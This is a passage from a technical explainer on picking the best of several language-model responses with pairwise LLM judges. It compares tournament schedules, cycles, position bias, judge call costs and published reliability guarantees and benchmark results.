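In a sequential pass, the effect of position grows with the size of the pool. If 64 responses are equally good and the judge picks at random, each has a 1 in 64 chance of winning a knockout. In a sequential pass, the last response wins half the time, the one before it wins a quarter of the time, and the first almost never wins. Shuffling gives every response an equal chance of coming last, but the one that does still has the advantage.

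### Rerun agreement

One way to measure the influence of chance is to ask how often two independent runs on the same pool return the same response. This probability is the *rerun agreement*. If response i wins with probability pᵢ, both runs return it with probability pᵢ², so

rerun agreement = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

With a deterministic judge and a random bracket, A, B and C each win one third of the time, so two runs pick the same response with probability 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. With one random judgment per match, that probability is 0.375² + 0.203² + 0.384² + 0.038², or about 0.33. For the sequential pass, the two probabilities are 1/3 and 0.31. Rerunning either method on the same four responses would therefore give a different answer about two times in three.

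Both the draw and the judge contribute to this, and removing the randomness from either one alone does little here. Repeating each comparison many times would make the judge's verdicts almost deterministic, but agreement would stay at about one third. Fixing the bracket while the judge remains random gives agreement of 0.44, 0.31 or 0.32, depending on the bracket.

Rerun agreement also depends on the structure of the cycle. With a deterministic judge, rerun agreement for W, X, Y and Z is 0.56 for a knockout and 0.31 for a sequential pass, whereas it is 1 for both when there is a Condorcet winner.

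Rerun agreement does not measure quality. A rule that always returns the first response in the pool has perfect agreement. Low agreement does little harm when the possible winners are equally good, but it is more serious when they differ in ways the user cares about, such as giving different answers to a factual question.

The maximal lottery for the same pool has a rerun agreement of one half, which is higher, and no response beats its pick more than half the time. A random bracket doesn't guarantee that limit. With a deterministic judge, the bracket picks A, B and C with equal probability, and A's average probability of being preferred to the winner is 0.60, counting A against itself as half a win.

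If the judge is deterministic, developers can make the selection repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that determines how the computer shuffles the pool. This is useful for finding bugs and checking a published result, but it does not justify the choice, because another seed would have been just as reasonable and might have returned a different response. Even with the same seed, the winner can change if the responses start in a different order, because the seed only determines how positions in the pool are shuffled. Measuring rerun agreement properly requires a new seed for each run.

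### How far a chosen draw can go

A developer who tries several seeds for the bracket and keeps the result they like best is partly choosing the winner. Sports organisers and election officials could also influence who wins by choosing the bracket, and researchers have studied how much power this gives them. In *On the Complexity of Schedule Control Problems for Knockout Tournaments*, Vu, Altman and Shoham (2009) study how hard it is to compute a bracket that favours a particular competitor.

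The number of possible brackets grows from 3 for four responses to 315 for eight and about 639 million for sixteen. Lang and colleagues left open how hard it is to tell whether a given candidate can win some balanced bracket when all the head-to-head results are known. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues proved in *Fixing a Balanced Knockout Tournament* (2014) that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of candidates grows.

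This offers little protection in practice. The best algorithm known in 2015 for finding a favourable bracket takes a number of steps that grows roughly as 2ⁿ (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2015, *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?*), and 2ⁿ is only 65,536 for sixteen responses. A favourable bracket is also easy to find for many strong candidates. Kim and colleagues show that any Copeland winner can win some balanced bracket when the number of candidates is a power of two. In the pool of A, B, C and D, all three members of the cycle are Copeland winners, and each wins one of the brackets.

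In each round, their method takes the candidates that the chosen one can beat and pairs as many of them as possible with the candidates that beat the chosen one. Those rivals are eliminated without meeting the chosen one, which is how K won the eight-response bracket above.

Even a weak candidate can win if the bracket favors it. Kim and colleagues model candidates with a true order, where the better one wins each match except with a small probability p. They find that in large tournaments, every candidate is likely to have some bracket it would win once p reaches a constant multiple of ln n / n. This would not hold for a much lower p, because even the weakest candidate has to beat log₂ n opponents.

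*Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments* (2021) builds such a bracket for a candidate x by finding one opponent for each round that x can beat. It then divides the remaining candidates among these opponents to form groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on, so that each opponent can win its own group. With eight candidates, x first beats a single opponent, then the winner of a group of two, and finally the winner of a group of four.

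A random draw is very unlikely to produce a bracket like this for a weak response. The weakest of 64 responses needs six wins, and it can expect to beat six of the others only if the upset rate is at least about 10%. At a 10% rate, its chance of winning a random bracket is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A random draw is much more likely to change the winner among responses that are close in quality or form a cycle.

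Restricting the draw reduces this power. Tournament organisers often "seed" the strongest players, placing them so that they cannot meet in the early rounds. Without this restriction, a king that beats at least half the field can always win some bracket. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) finds that this guarantee largely disappears under seeding. A language-model system could seed responses by their scores from a scalar reward model, but the final choice would then depend partly on those scores, and any cycle among the top responses would remain.

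## Round robin and the number of judge calls

A *round robin* compares every pair of responses. Each of the n responses has n − 1 opponents, and multiplying these numbers counts each pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is n/2 times as many as in a knockout.

| Pool size | Knockout or sequential pass | Round robin | Round robin, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 7 | 28 | 56 |
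| 16 | 15 | 120 | 240 |
| 64 | 63 | 2,016 | 4,032 |
| 128 | 127 | 8,128 | 16,256 |

Position bias is the reason for the last column. Repeating each judgment K times with each of m different judges raises the total to n(n − 1) · K · m judge calls. With three repeats and two judges, a pool of eight takes 336 calls and a pool of 64 takes 24,192.

Each call also takes more compute than a scoring call, because the judge processes two responses instead of one. Suppose 64 responses have 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). A scalar reward model processes 64,000 tokens of responses. A round robin in both orders processes every response 126 times, for a total of about 8 million tokens.

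The waiting time need not grow as fast as the number of calls. Jiang and colleagues point out that the comparisons in a round robin are independent, so they can all run in parallel. If a system can make 100 calls at once and each takes two seconds, 2,016 comparisons finish in 42 seconds, which is still faster than a sequential pass.

### From a full table to one response

The simplest way to use a full table is to count wins, which is called the Copeland rule. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) traces this rule to the thirteenth-century writer Ramon Llull. The machine translation system it describes compares pairs of candidate translations in both orders, gives a candidate 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and ranks the candidates by their total.

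The average win rate uses the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins. If the judge has position bias, its two probabilities for a pair, one for each response when it comes first, do not add up to 1, as *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of winning when A comes first, and gives B a 45% chance when B comes first. A's chance is then 55% in the second order, so its average over both orders is 62.5%.

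A third option is to add up log-odds, which gives more weight to near-certain verdicts. Raising a probability from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only 0.04 to a sum of probabilities but 1.65 to a sum of log-odds, as much as raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.84. This weighting is reasonable if the judge's extreme probabilities are accurate. If the judge is overconfident, one comparison can decide the result.

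Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. *Who can we trust?* favours this over counting or averaging, which treat each comparison separately and do not require the results to be consistent. On a full table, however, the fit selects the same response as the average win rate. For every response i, the best-fitting scores satisfy

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ P(i ≻ j)

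where both sums run over the opponents of i. The left side increases with rᵢ, so the response with the largest sum of probabilities also gets the highest score.

For the pool of A, B, C and D, the fitted scores are 1.43, 0.99, 1.48 and 0, so C wins, as it does by average win rate. The scores imply that A beats B 61% of the time, but the rate in the table is 90%. They also imply that C usually beats B, although B beats C in the table. The fitted scores don't show the cycle, and they give no better reason to choose C than the average win rate does.

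A Bradley-Terry fit is more useful when the table is incomplete, because it can allow for some responses having faced stronger opponents than others. It can also weight the comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a judge label each preference as slight, clear or strong, and they give stronger preferences more weight in the fit. They use the resulting scores to train a coding agent, not to select a response.

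Elo ratings use a similar formula but update the two responses' ratings after each comparison, so the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once avoids this problem.

A round robin can select different responses when it is rerun, even though it compares every pair. Suppose the judge samples one verdict for each pair of A, B, C and D, and the rule selects the response with the most wins, breaking ties at random. A wins 37% of the time, B 20%, C 40% and D 4%. Rerun agreement is 0.33, the same as for a random knockout, which uses half as many comparisons. If the judge instead reports its probabilities and the rule adds them up, C wins every time.

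### LLM-Blender's comparison

*LLM-BLENDER* provides an early test of whether using the full table leads to a better choice of response. Jiang and colleagues compared three ways to use the same trained judge. *MaxLogits* adds up the judge's raw confidence scores over all opponents and both orders, *MaxWins* counts wins in both orders, and the "bubble" method is the sequential pass described earlier.

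The experiments used 15 candidates from each of two decoding methods and measured how closely the selected text matched a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 scores the summaries and CIDEr scores the short sentences. Higher is better for both.

| Task and model | Default output | Sequential pass | MaxWins | MaxLogits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, PEGASUS | 44.56 | 47.29 | 47.29 | 47.39 |
| Summaries, GPT-3 | 37.96 | 40.41 | 40.37 | 40.48 |
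| Sentences, T5-large | 15.48 | 15.93 | 15.91 | 15.86 |
| Sentences, GPT-3 | 11.12 | 13.85 | 13.76 | 14.07 |

Selecting a response by any of these methods gives most of the gain. For the PEGASUS summaries, the sequential pass achieves 96% of MaxLogits's improvement. The differences between methods are small here, and MaxLogits comes last on the T5-large sentences, although the paper's main text describes it as "much better than MaxWins".

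Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons with two methods. In one, they filled in the table gradually and used MaxLogits to select a response from the results so far. In the other, they ran several sequential passes and kept the response that won most often. The sequential passes did better when there were few comparisons, but MaxLogits overtook them as the number grew. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a single pass is usually more efficient.

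### Checking the champion

A knockout does not show whether its champion would beat the opponents it never met. Comparing it with them costs much less than a round robin:

1. Run a knockout, which takes n − 1 comparisons.
2. Compare the champion with every response it has not met.
3. If it beats them all, it is the Condorcet winner. If it loses to any of them, the pool has no Condorcet winner.

The last step works because every other response has already lost in the knockout. As before, this assumes a deterministic judge with no ties. If all byes are in the first round, the champion has met at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ opponents, where the brackets mean rounding down. The total is therefore at most

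(n − 1) + (n − 1 − ⌊log₂ n⌋) = 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2

A knockout tournament, followed by comparing the winner with every response it hasn't met, takes 11 comparisons for eight responses and 120 for 64, while a round robin takes 28 and 2,016. A sequential pass followed by the same check can take 2n − 3 comparisons, or 125 for 64 responses, because a winner that came last in the sequence has met only one opponent.

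If the champion fails the check, the results also identify a cycle. In the bracket that pairs A with B and C with D, A beats B, C beats D, and C then beats A. The check compares C with B, the only response it has not met, and B wins. Four comparisons are therefore enough to show that A, B and C form a cycle. In general, the response that beats the champion lost to another response in the bracket, which lost to another, and so on up to the champion.

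No method can guarantee an answer with fewer comparisons. In *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, Dey (2016) credits this 1997 result to Balasubramanian and colleagues. Procaccia (2008) rediscovered it in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem*.

### Finding a Copeland winner or a king

When the check finds a cycle, the system still has to choose a response. Finding all the Copeland winners can require every comparison in the table. Dey proves this with an odd number of responses arranged in a circle, where each beats the next (n − 1)/2. All the responses have the same number of wins, so all are Copeland winners. Reversing any single result changes the set of winners, so a method that skips even one pair can return the wrong set.

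Best-of-n needs only one winner, but finding one can take almost as many comparisons as a full round robin. Reversing any result in Dey's circle gives one response an extra win and makes it the only Copeland winner. A method that returns response w can therefore skip only comparisons that w loses, because reversing any other skipped result would make a different response the sole winner. Response w loses (n − 1)/2 comparisons, so with 63 responses the method must make at least 1,922 of the 1,953 comparisons. *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2026) shows more generally that finding one Copeland winner takes a number of comparisons proportional to n² in the worst case.

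These results leave room for savings on easier pools. Dey shows that if the top cycle has at most a fixed number of responses, an algorithm can find all the Copeland winners with a number of comparisons that grows roughly as n log n. A pool with a few strong responses in a cycle and many weak ones therefore needs far fewer comparisons than a pool whose responses form one large circle.

Finding a king is easier still if the method can choose responses at random. A simplified version of an algorithm from *On the communication complexity of finding a king in a tournament* (2024) works as follows:

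1. Pick a response at random and compare it with all the others that remain.
2. Keep only the responses that beat it. If there are none, return the picked response.
3. Otherwise, repeat with the responses that are left.

The returned response beats every earlier pick, because it survived each of those rounds. Each earlier pick beat the responses it eliminated, so those responses are at most two steps away from the returned response. The returned response also beats everything left in the last round, so it is a king.

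A randomly picked response loses to half its opponents on average, so each round roughly halves the pool. The expected total is at most 2(n − 1) comparisons, or 126 for 64 responses. The comparisons in each round can run in parallel. In the earlier election among W, X, Y and Z, this method returns W half the time and X and Z each a quarter of the time. It never returns Y, which won 8% of the sequential passes.

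This method always returns a king, so it has the same distortion bound as the Copeland rule but needs far fewer judge calls. It also returns the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, because nothing beats a Condorcet winner and so no other response can be a king. When there are several kings, the result can vary between runs.

It is not known exactly how many comparisons are needed to find a king without randomness. In 2003, Shen, Sheng and Wu found a method that uses on the order of n^(3/2) comparisons and proved that every method without randomness needs at least on the order of n^(4/3). *Hardness of Finding Kings and Strong Kings* (2025) reports that these were still the best known bounds, and *A King for Almost Everyone* (2026) gives the same bounds.

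The saving in comparisons disappears if the chosen response must be a *strong king*, meaning a king that has more two-step routes to each response that beats it than that response has back to it. Every Copeland winner is a strong king. *Hardness of Finding Kings and Strong Kings* proves that finding a strong king takes a number of comparisons proportional to n², even for a randomized algorithm.

### Double elimination, Swiss rounds and sampled opponents

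Other schedules need more comparisons than a knockout but far fewer than a round robin. In *double elimination*, a response is out after its second loss. Every response except the winner loses twice, and the winner loses at most once, so the schedule takes 2n − 2 or 2n − 1 comparisons.

A second chance protects a good response from one unlucky verdict, but it does little about cycles. In the earlier bracket, which pairs A with B and C with D, A and C win their matches, and C then beats A. Among the responses with one loss, B eliminates D, and A then eliminates B. C beats A again in the final and wins, as it would in an ordinary knockout. The schedule uses six comparisons, enough to compare every pair once, but it compares A with B twice and A with C twice, and never compares C with B, which would beat C.

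A *Swiss tournament* eliminates no responses. Each round pairs responses that have similar win-loss records and have not yet been compared with each other. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) ranks debate strategies this way, using ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds. For 64 responses, that takes six rounds of 32 comparisons, or 192 in total.

These extra comparisons help rank the whole field, but they may not change the winner. Suppose the pool size is a power of two, the judge gives no ties, and each round pairs unbeaten responses with each other. The number of unbeaten responses halves every round, so after log₂ n rounds only one is left, and it has the most wins. The matches between unbeaten responses form an ordinary knockout. In a pool of 64, that knockout uses 63 comparisons, and the other 129 affect only the places below first. To improve the selection, the system must run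 more rounds or use the margin of each win.

*PsychePass* (2026), which ranks language models by their skill as therapists, finds that four Swiss rounds give rankings very similar to those of a full round robin at about twice the efficiency. Four rounds take 2n comparisons, which is half of a round robin when n is 9. With 64 responses, four rounds would leave out 94% of the pairs, so the rankings could be less similar to those of a full round robin.

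Another approach compares each response with a few randomly chosen opponents. The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to n, and four or five opponents per response can be enough, as the next section explains. However, a response's win rate also depends on the random choice of opponents. In the pool of A, B, C and D, C has a win rate of 0.95 if it is compared only with D, but 0.40 if it is compared only with B.

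Some systems need a full ranking, for example to combine the best three responses. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones. It takes at most 321 comparisons for 64 responses, but it relies on the judge's preferences being transitive. When the judge is unsure about a pair, a second version keeps both possible orders and continues with the more likely rankings. This makes the result less dependent on a single verdict, but it can raise the number of comparisons towards that of a round robin.

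### The Probabilistic Pivot Tournament

A schedule can also spend most of its comparisons on the responses that look strongest. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, do this with the *Probabilistic Pivot Tournament*:

1. Arrange the n responses in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. This takes n comparisons. Each response appears first in one prompt and second in the other, so position bias cancels out on average.
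2. Rank the responses by their average probability of winning, and make the top k the *pivots*.
3. Compare every other response with every pivot, and compare the pivots with each other.
4. Combine these results with those from the ring, and return the response with the highest average.

The number of comparisons is

n + k(n − k) + k(k − 1)/2

With 20 responses and three pivots, the schedule takes 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons, while a round robin takes 190. The saving is small for small pools, such as eight responses, where the schedule takes 26 comparisons instead of 28. The formula also counts some pairs twice, since a pivot may be compared with its ring neighbours again.

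| Pool size | Knockout and check | Double elimination, at most | Swiss, log₂ n rounds | Three pivots | Round robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 26 | 28 |
| 16 | 26 | 31 | 32 | 58 | 120 |
| 64 | 120 | 127 | 192 | 250 | 2,016 |
| 128 | 247 | 255 | 448 | 506 | 8,128 |

In each comparison, the judge scores both responses on a 20-step scale. Kwok and colleagues average the possible scores for each response, weighted by their probabilities, and rescale the average to between 0 and 1. They then apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between the two averages, so the probability of winning always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Within that range the formula is almost a straight line, so the tournament in effect ranks responses by their average score margin.

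A response's score can change with its opponent because the judge's input includes both responses, so cycles are still possible. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), which reuses the method, writes each score as conditional on the other response. If each response kept the same score against every opponent, the scores would form a single ranking and the tournament would be unnecessary.

Kwok and colleagues tested the schedule on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, with 20 attempts per task. It did better than the schedule in *V1* while using fewer comparisons, and its results improved as they added pivots. Their complete system solved 86.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench V2, but that figure reflects the finer scoring as well as the schedule.

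Judging each pair on three criteria triples the number of calls. In Kwok and colleagues' tests, the judge's accuracy on pairs was 78.3% with three criteria, up from between 75.2% and 76.4% with one.

One weakness is that pivots and other responses face different opponents. Suppose four of the 20 responses are equally good and each beats the other 16 with probability 0.6, but only three of the four become pivots. If all their ring neighbours are ordinary responses, each pivot has an average win rate of 0.59, while the fourth good response averages 0.54 because most of its opponents are pivots. Dividing by the number of comparisons does not correct for this, but fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results could.

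### Comparing embeddings instead of texts

The number of judge calls in a round robin grows quadratically with n because the judge reads two responses together. Its work on one pair cannot be reused for another, so each pair needs a separate call. A scalar reward model reads each response only once, but its scores cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues also reads each response once, but gives it a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, and the log-odds that it beats response j are

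s(i ≻ j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

The probability that response i beats response j is σ(s). Swapping i and j reverses the sign of s (skew-symmetry), so the two probabilities always add up to 1 and there is no position bias. A pool of 64 responses needs 64 model calls. The 2,016 comparisons between pairs then take only simple arithmetic, so the system can use any selection rule that needs the full table.

Three points spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle:

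- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

For A against B, the formula gives 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. B against C and C against A give the same value, so each response beats the next with probability σ(0.87), or about 0.70.

Bradley-Terry is the special case where every response has y = 1 and x equal to its reward, which reduces the formula to xᵢ − xⱼ. The full model uses several pairs of numbers, applies the formula to each pair and sums the results with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that n pairs of numbers per response are enough to represent any table of n responses.

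The model cannot represent the pool of A, B, C and D with only one pair of numbers per response. The pair places each response at a point on a plane, and a response beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Since D loses to A, B and C, all three must lie within the same half-turn. Points within a half-turn always form a consistent ranking, so the model cannot reproduce the cycle among A, B and C.

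Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove a similar result for a response that beats every member of a cycle. Representing it takes more than one pair of numbers, and no fixed number of pairs is enough for every cycle. Their solution is to add an ordinary reward to the formula:

s(i ≻ j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + (cyclic part)

If the cyclic part is never larger than 1, giving A, B and C a reward of 2 and D a reward of 0 ensures that D loses to all three, however A, B and C compare with one another. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, this design did better than both Bradley-Terry and the General Preference Model. The gain was 1.23% for one small base model.

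*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses the General Preference Model during training and represents each response as three pairs of numbers. The method samples eight responses to a prompt and compares each with the other seven. The model embeds each response once, so it runs eight times instead of the 28 needed to read every pair together.

Zhang and colleagues prove that suitable embeddings exist for any table, but a trained model has to produce each response's embedding without seeing the other responses. It can therefore miss a flaw that shows only when two responses are read side by side. A judge that reads both responses can catch such a flaw, but it needs a separate call for each pair.

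## Judge errors, repeated comparisons and the guarantees that survive

A judge's verdicts can form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, for three reasons. The judge may have made a random error, which it might not repeat on a second call. It may make the same error every time. Or its preferences may really be cyclic. The verdicts look the same in each case, but extra judge calls correct only random errors.

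### Errors that look like cycles

Suppose the true order of three responses, from best to worst, is 1, 2, 3. If the judge misjudges only the pair 1 and 3, its verdicts are 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, which form a cycle. If it misjudges only the pair 1 and 2, its verdicts put the responses in the order 2, 1, 3. That ranking is consistent but has the wrong response on top, so verdicts without a cycle can still contain errors.

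If each verdict is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the verdicts form a cycle when the verdict on 1 and 3 is the only wrong one or the only right one. The probability is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

An error rate of 10% therefore creates a cycle 9% of the time. The maximum is 25%, for a judge that tosses a coin.

Asking the judge K times about each pair and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors, but only if a single call is more likely to be right than wrong. The table shows how often the better response wins the majority.

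| Calls per pair | Better response wins 70% of single calls | Better response wins 40% of single calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 21 | 97% | 17% |

The last column shows a *systematic error*. The judge favours the worse response on average, so repeating the call makes the wrong verdict more likely. If a coin decides ties, an even number of calls wastes one of them, because two calls are exactly as accurate as one, and four are as accurate as three.

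Repetition makes a stable cycle easier to see. With one call per pair, the verdicts on A, B and C in the earlier four-response pool form a cycle 34% of the time. With 65 calls per pair, they do so about 90% of the time. So many calls are needed because B beats C, and C beats A, with a probability of only 0.60 each. When the responses have a true order and the judge has a 30% error rate, repetition makes cycles less common. They appear 21% of the time with one call per pair and under 3% of the time with 21 calls.

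However, repeated calls cannot distinguish a stable cycle from a systematic error, because a judge that always compares responses 1 and 3 incorrectly gives the same verdicts as a judge with cyclic preferences. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a known correct answer.

### Position bias and swapped orders

Position bias is a systematic error that developers can test for by swapping the two responses. Suppose three responses are equally good and the judge always picks the one shown first. If the prompts show A before B, B before C and C before A, the verdicts form a cycle, and repeating the prompts gives the same cycle. Swapping the order in each prompt reverses this cycle, whereas a cycle in the judge's real preferences would keep its direction.

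A weaker bias can still change the winner. Suppose A is better than B, and A wins 80% of calls when it comes first but only 40% when it comes second. If the system always shows A second, A wins a majority of 21 calls only 17% of the time. Using each order for half of the calls raises A's average win rate to 60%, so on average A wins most of the calls.

This averaging preserves the direction of a preference if position always changes the log-odds by the same amount, but it reduces the margin. Suppose the judge would choose A 73% of the time without position bias, which is a log-odds of 1, and that being first adds 3 to A's log-odds while being second subtracts 3. A then wins 98% of calls when it is first and 12% when it is second, for an average of 55%. Swapping also does not correct errors that do not depend on position, such as a preference for a convincing but wrong argument.

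In *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) present each pair of responses in one order for half of its comparisons and in the other order for the rest. When one model made all the comparisons, using more than two per pair hardly changed their results. They attribute this to the judge's low temperature, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same output every time. Two calls in the same order would be no better than one, so the second call helps by covering the other order.

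### A guarantee for knockouts

Chen and colleagues also prove that a knockout can be reliable even if its judge often makes mistakes. They study problems where each response is either correct or incorrect, and make two assumptions about the problem:

- The reference policy produces a correct response with probability at least p_gen, which is above zero.
- When the judge compares any correct response with any incorrect one, it picks the correct one with probability at least p_comp, which is above one half.

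With n responses and K independent judge calls per match, the probability that the knockout returns an incorrect response satisfies

failure ≤ (1 − p_gen)ⁿ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ · exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The first term is the probability that the pool contains no correct response. For the second, we follow any correct response through the bracket. If it meets an incorrect response, the judge has to choose correctly. If it meets another correct response, either can win, and we then follow the winner. The judge therefore has to be right in at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ matches, and its errors in other matches don't matter. The exponential is an upper bound on the probability that a majority of K calls picks the wrong response in one of these matches.

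The bound is loose. If p_gen is 0.2 and p_comp is 0.7, it takes 19 responses and 67 calls per match, or 1,225 model calls in total, to guarantee a failure rate of at most 5% with each term contributing half. For a majority of 21 calls, the exponential term guarantees an accuracy of only 81%, while the true figure is 97%. With one call per match, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

Chen and colleagues have a second theorem for a fixed number of calls per match, which can be as low as one. Let pᵢ be the probability that a response still in the tournament after i rounds is correct, and let q be the probability that a majority of K calls picks the correct response. Two correct responses always produce a correct winner, and a mixed pair does so with probability at least q, so

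pᵢ₊₁ ≥ pᵢ² + 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)q = pᵢ + (2q − 1)(pᵢ − pᵢ²)

With p_gen = 0.2, p_comp = 0.7 and one call per match, the first round raises the guaranteed probability from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.264. Repeating the calculation gives the second column of the table. The last column shows a sequential pass in which the judge is right on exactly 70% of mixed pairs.

| Pool size | Knockout, 1 call per match | Knockout, 3 calls per match | Sequential pass, 1 call per match |
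|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

The knockout's success rate approaches 1 as the pool grows, but the sequential pass never exceeds 37%. When the sequential pass has a correct favourite, the next response is incorrect 80% of the time and then wins 30% of the time, so each step has a 24% chance of replacing a correct favourite with an incorrect response. In a knockout, opponents in later rounds have also won their earlier comparisons, so they are more likely to be correct.

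Once the success rate is high, each doubling of the pool multiplies the knockout's failure rate by about 0.6. Repeating each comparison can be more efficient than doubling the pool. A pool of 64 with three calls per match takes 253 model calls, including the 64 that produce the responses, and guarantees a success rate of 0.90. A pool of 128 with one call per match takes 255 and guarantees only 0.80. This advantage disappears if the repeated calls all make the same error.

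The strongest assumption is that the judge does better than chance on every mixed pair. A single incorrect response that usually beats the correct ones violates this assumption, and larger pools are more likely to contain one.

### A guarantee for average win rates

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for a "league", which compares each response with K randomly chosen opponents and returns the one with the highest average win rate. It allows the judge to be usually wrong on some mixed pairs. The assumption is that the reference policy produces, with probability at least p_cs, a correct response whose average win rate exceeds that of every incorrect response by at least Δ. Here the average is over all responses that the reference policy could produce. The bound is

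failure ≤ (1 − p_cs)ⁿ + 2n · exp(−KΔ²/8) + 2n · exp(−(n − 1)Δ²/8)

The second term covers the error from using only K comparisons per response. The third covers the chance that the pool is an unusual sample of opponents. With p_cs = 0.2 and Δ = 0.2, the formula requires about 2,500 responses, and about 2,500 comparisons for each, to guarantee a failure rate below 5%. The theorem shows that failures become rare as both numbers grow, but it is of little use for choosing a practical pool size.

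Neither theorem's assumptions imply the other's. Chen and colleagues give two examples in which the reference policy produces the correct response with probability 0.2, Wrong 1 with probability 0.2, and Wrong 2 with probability 0.6.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beats Wrong 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Correct beats Wrong 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Wrong 1 beats Wrong 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Average win rate, Correct | 0.58 | 0.72 |
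| Average win rate, Wrong 1 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Average win rate, Wrong 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

In example 1, the correct response beats both others, so the knockout theorem applies. The league tends to return Wrong 1 because Wrong 1 wins heavily against the most common response. Weak responses had the same effect on the average win rate in the pool of A, B, C and D.

In example 2, the league works but the knockout assumption fails, because the judge prefers Wrong 1 to the correct response. With one call per match, a knockout returns the correct response 50% of the time in a pool of 8 and 63% in a pool of 64, but its success rate falls as the pool grows further. With enough repeated calls to make the outcomes of both the correct response's matchups certain, the success rate is 36% in a pool of 8 and 6% in a pool of 64. Repetition lowers the success rate because the correct response can beat Wrong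 1 only when the judge departs from its usual preference, and repeated calls remove those departures.

### Results on GPQA

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on GPQA, a set of over 1,000 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two open models with about 70 billion parameters each. They also used a mixture in which each model wrote half of the responses and made half of the comparisons. Each match used four calls.

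With the mixture, the knockout's accuracy rose from 45% with a single response to 55% with a pool of 64. On a harder subset, QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, improved from 60% to 72% with a pool of 16.

For every option except Llama 3.1 alone, these gains exceeded those of majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. Majority voting needs no judge, but it fails if a single wrong answer is more common than the right one. With the mixture, a knockout among 8 responses used only 36 model calls and did better than a majority vote among 64 responses.

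For the league, Chen and colleagues compared every pair of responses in pools of up to 16. Accuracy with the mixture rose from 45% to 53%. On the same responses, the league sometimes did better than the knockout and sometimes worse, but the differences were mostly small. Accuracy levelled off once each response had faced four or five opponents, which takes far fewer comparisons than the theorem requires.

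Because of the cost, Chen and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once and report no error bars. The results for smaller pools are steadier, because one bracket of 64 contains eight separate brackets of 8. Small differences between the methods are still weak evidence that one is better.

The theorems guarantee success only on problems that satisfy their assumptions, which explains why accuracy stayed well below 100%. Chen and colleagues estimated p_comp for each question and selected the questions where it was above one half and the pool contained both correct and incorrect responses. In new runs on these questions, the knockout's accuracy rose from 55% to 80% as the pool grew.

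They also found differences between subjects on another test, MMLU-Pro. All three options improved steadily on engineering questions, where a judge can compare two chains of reasoning step by step. In philosophy, Llama 3.1 improved more than the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparing answers to such questions helps little if the judge lacks the necessary knowledge, and p_comp might then be below one half.

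Using two models can help when each is good at different problems. Suppose one model has p_gen = 0.2 and p_comp = 0.7 on problem X, but never solves problem Y and judges answers to it at random. The other model has the same values with X and Y swapped. Each model alone can satisfy the assumptions on only one problem, but an equal mixture of the two has p_gen = 0.1 and p_comp = 0.6 on both.

### When cycles do no harm

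Some cycles do not matter for tasks with a right answer. Hanneke and colleagues divide responses into good and bad. They prove that if a pool contains at least one good response and the judge always picks a good response over a bad one, the response with the most wins in a round robin is good.

To prove it, let G be the number of good responses and B the number of bad ones:

- Every good response beats all the bad ones, so it has at least B wins.
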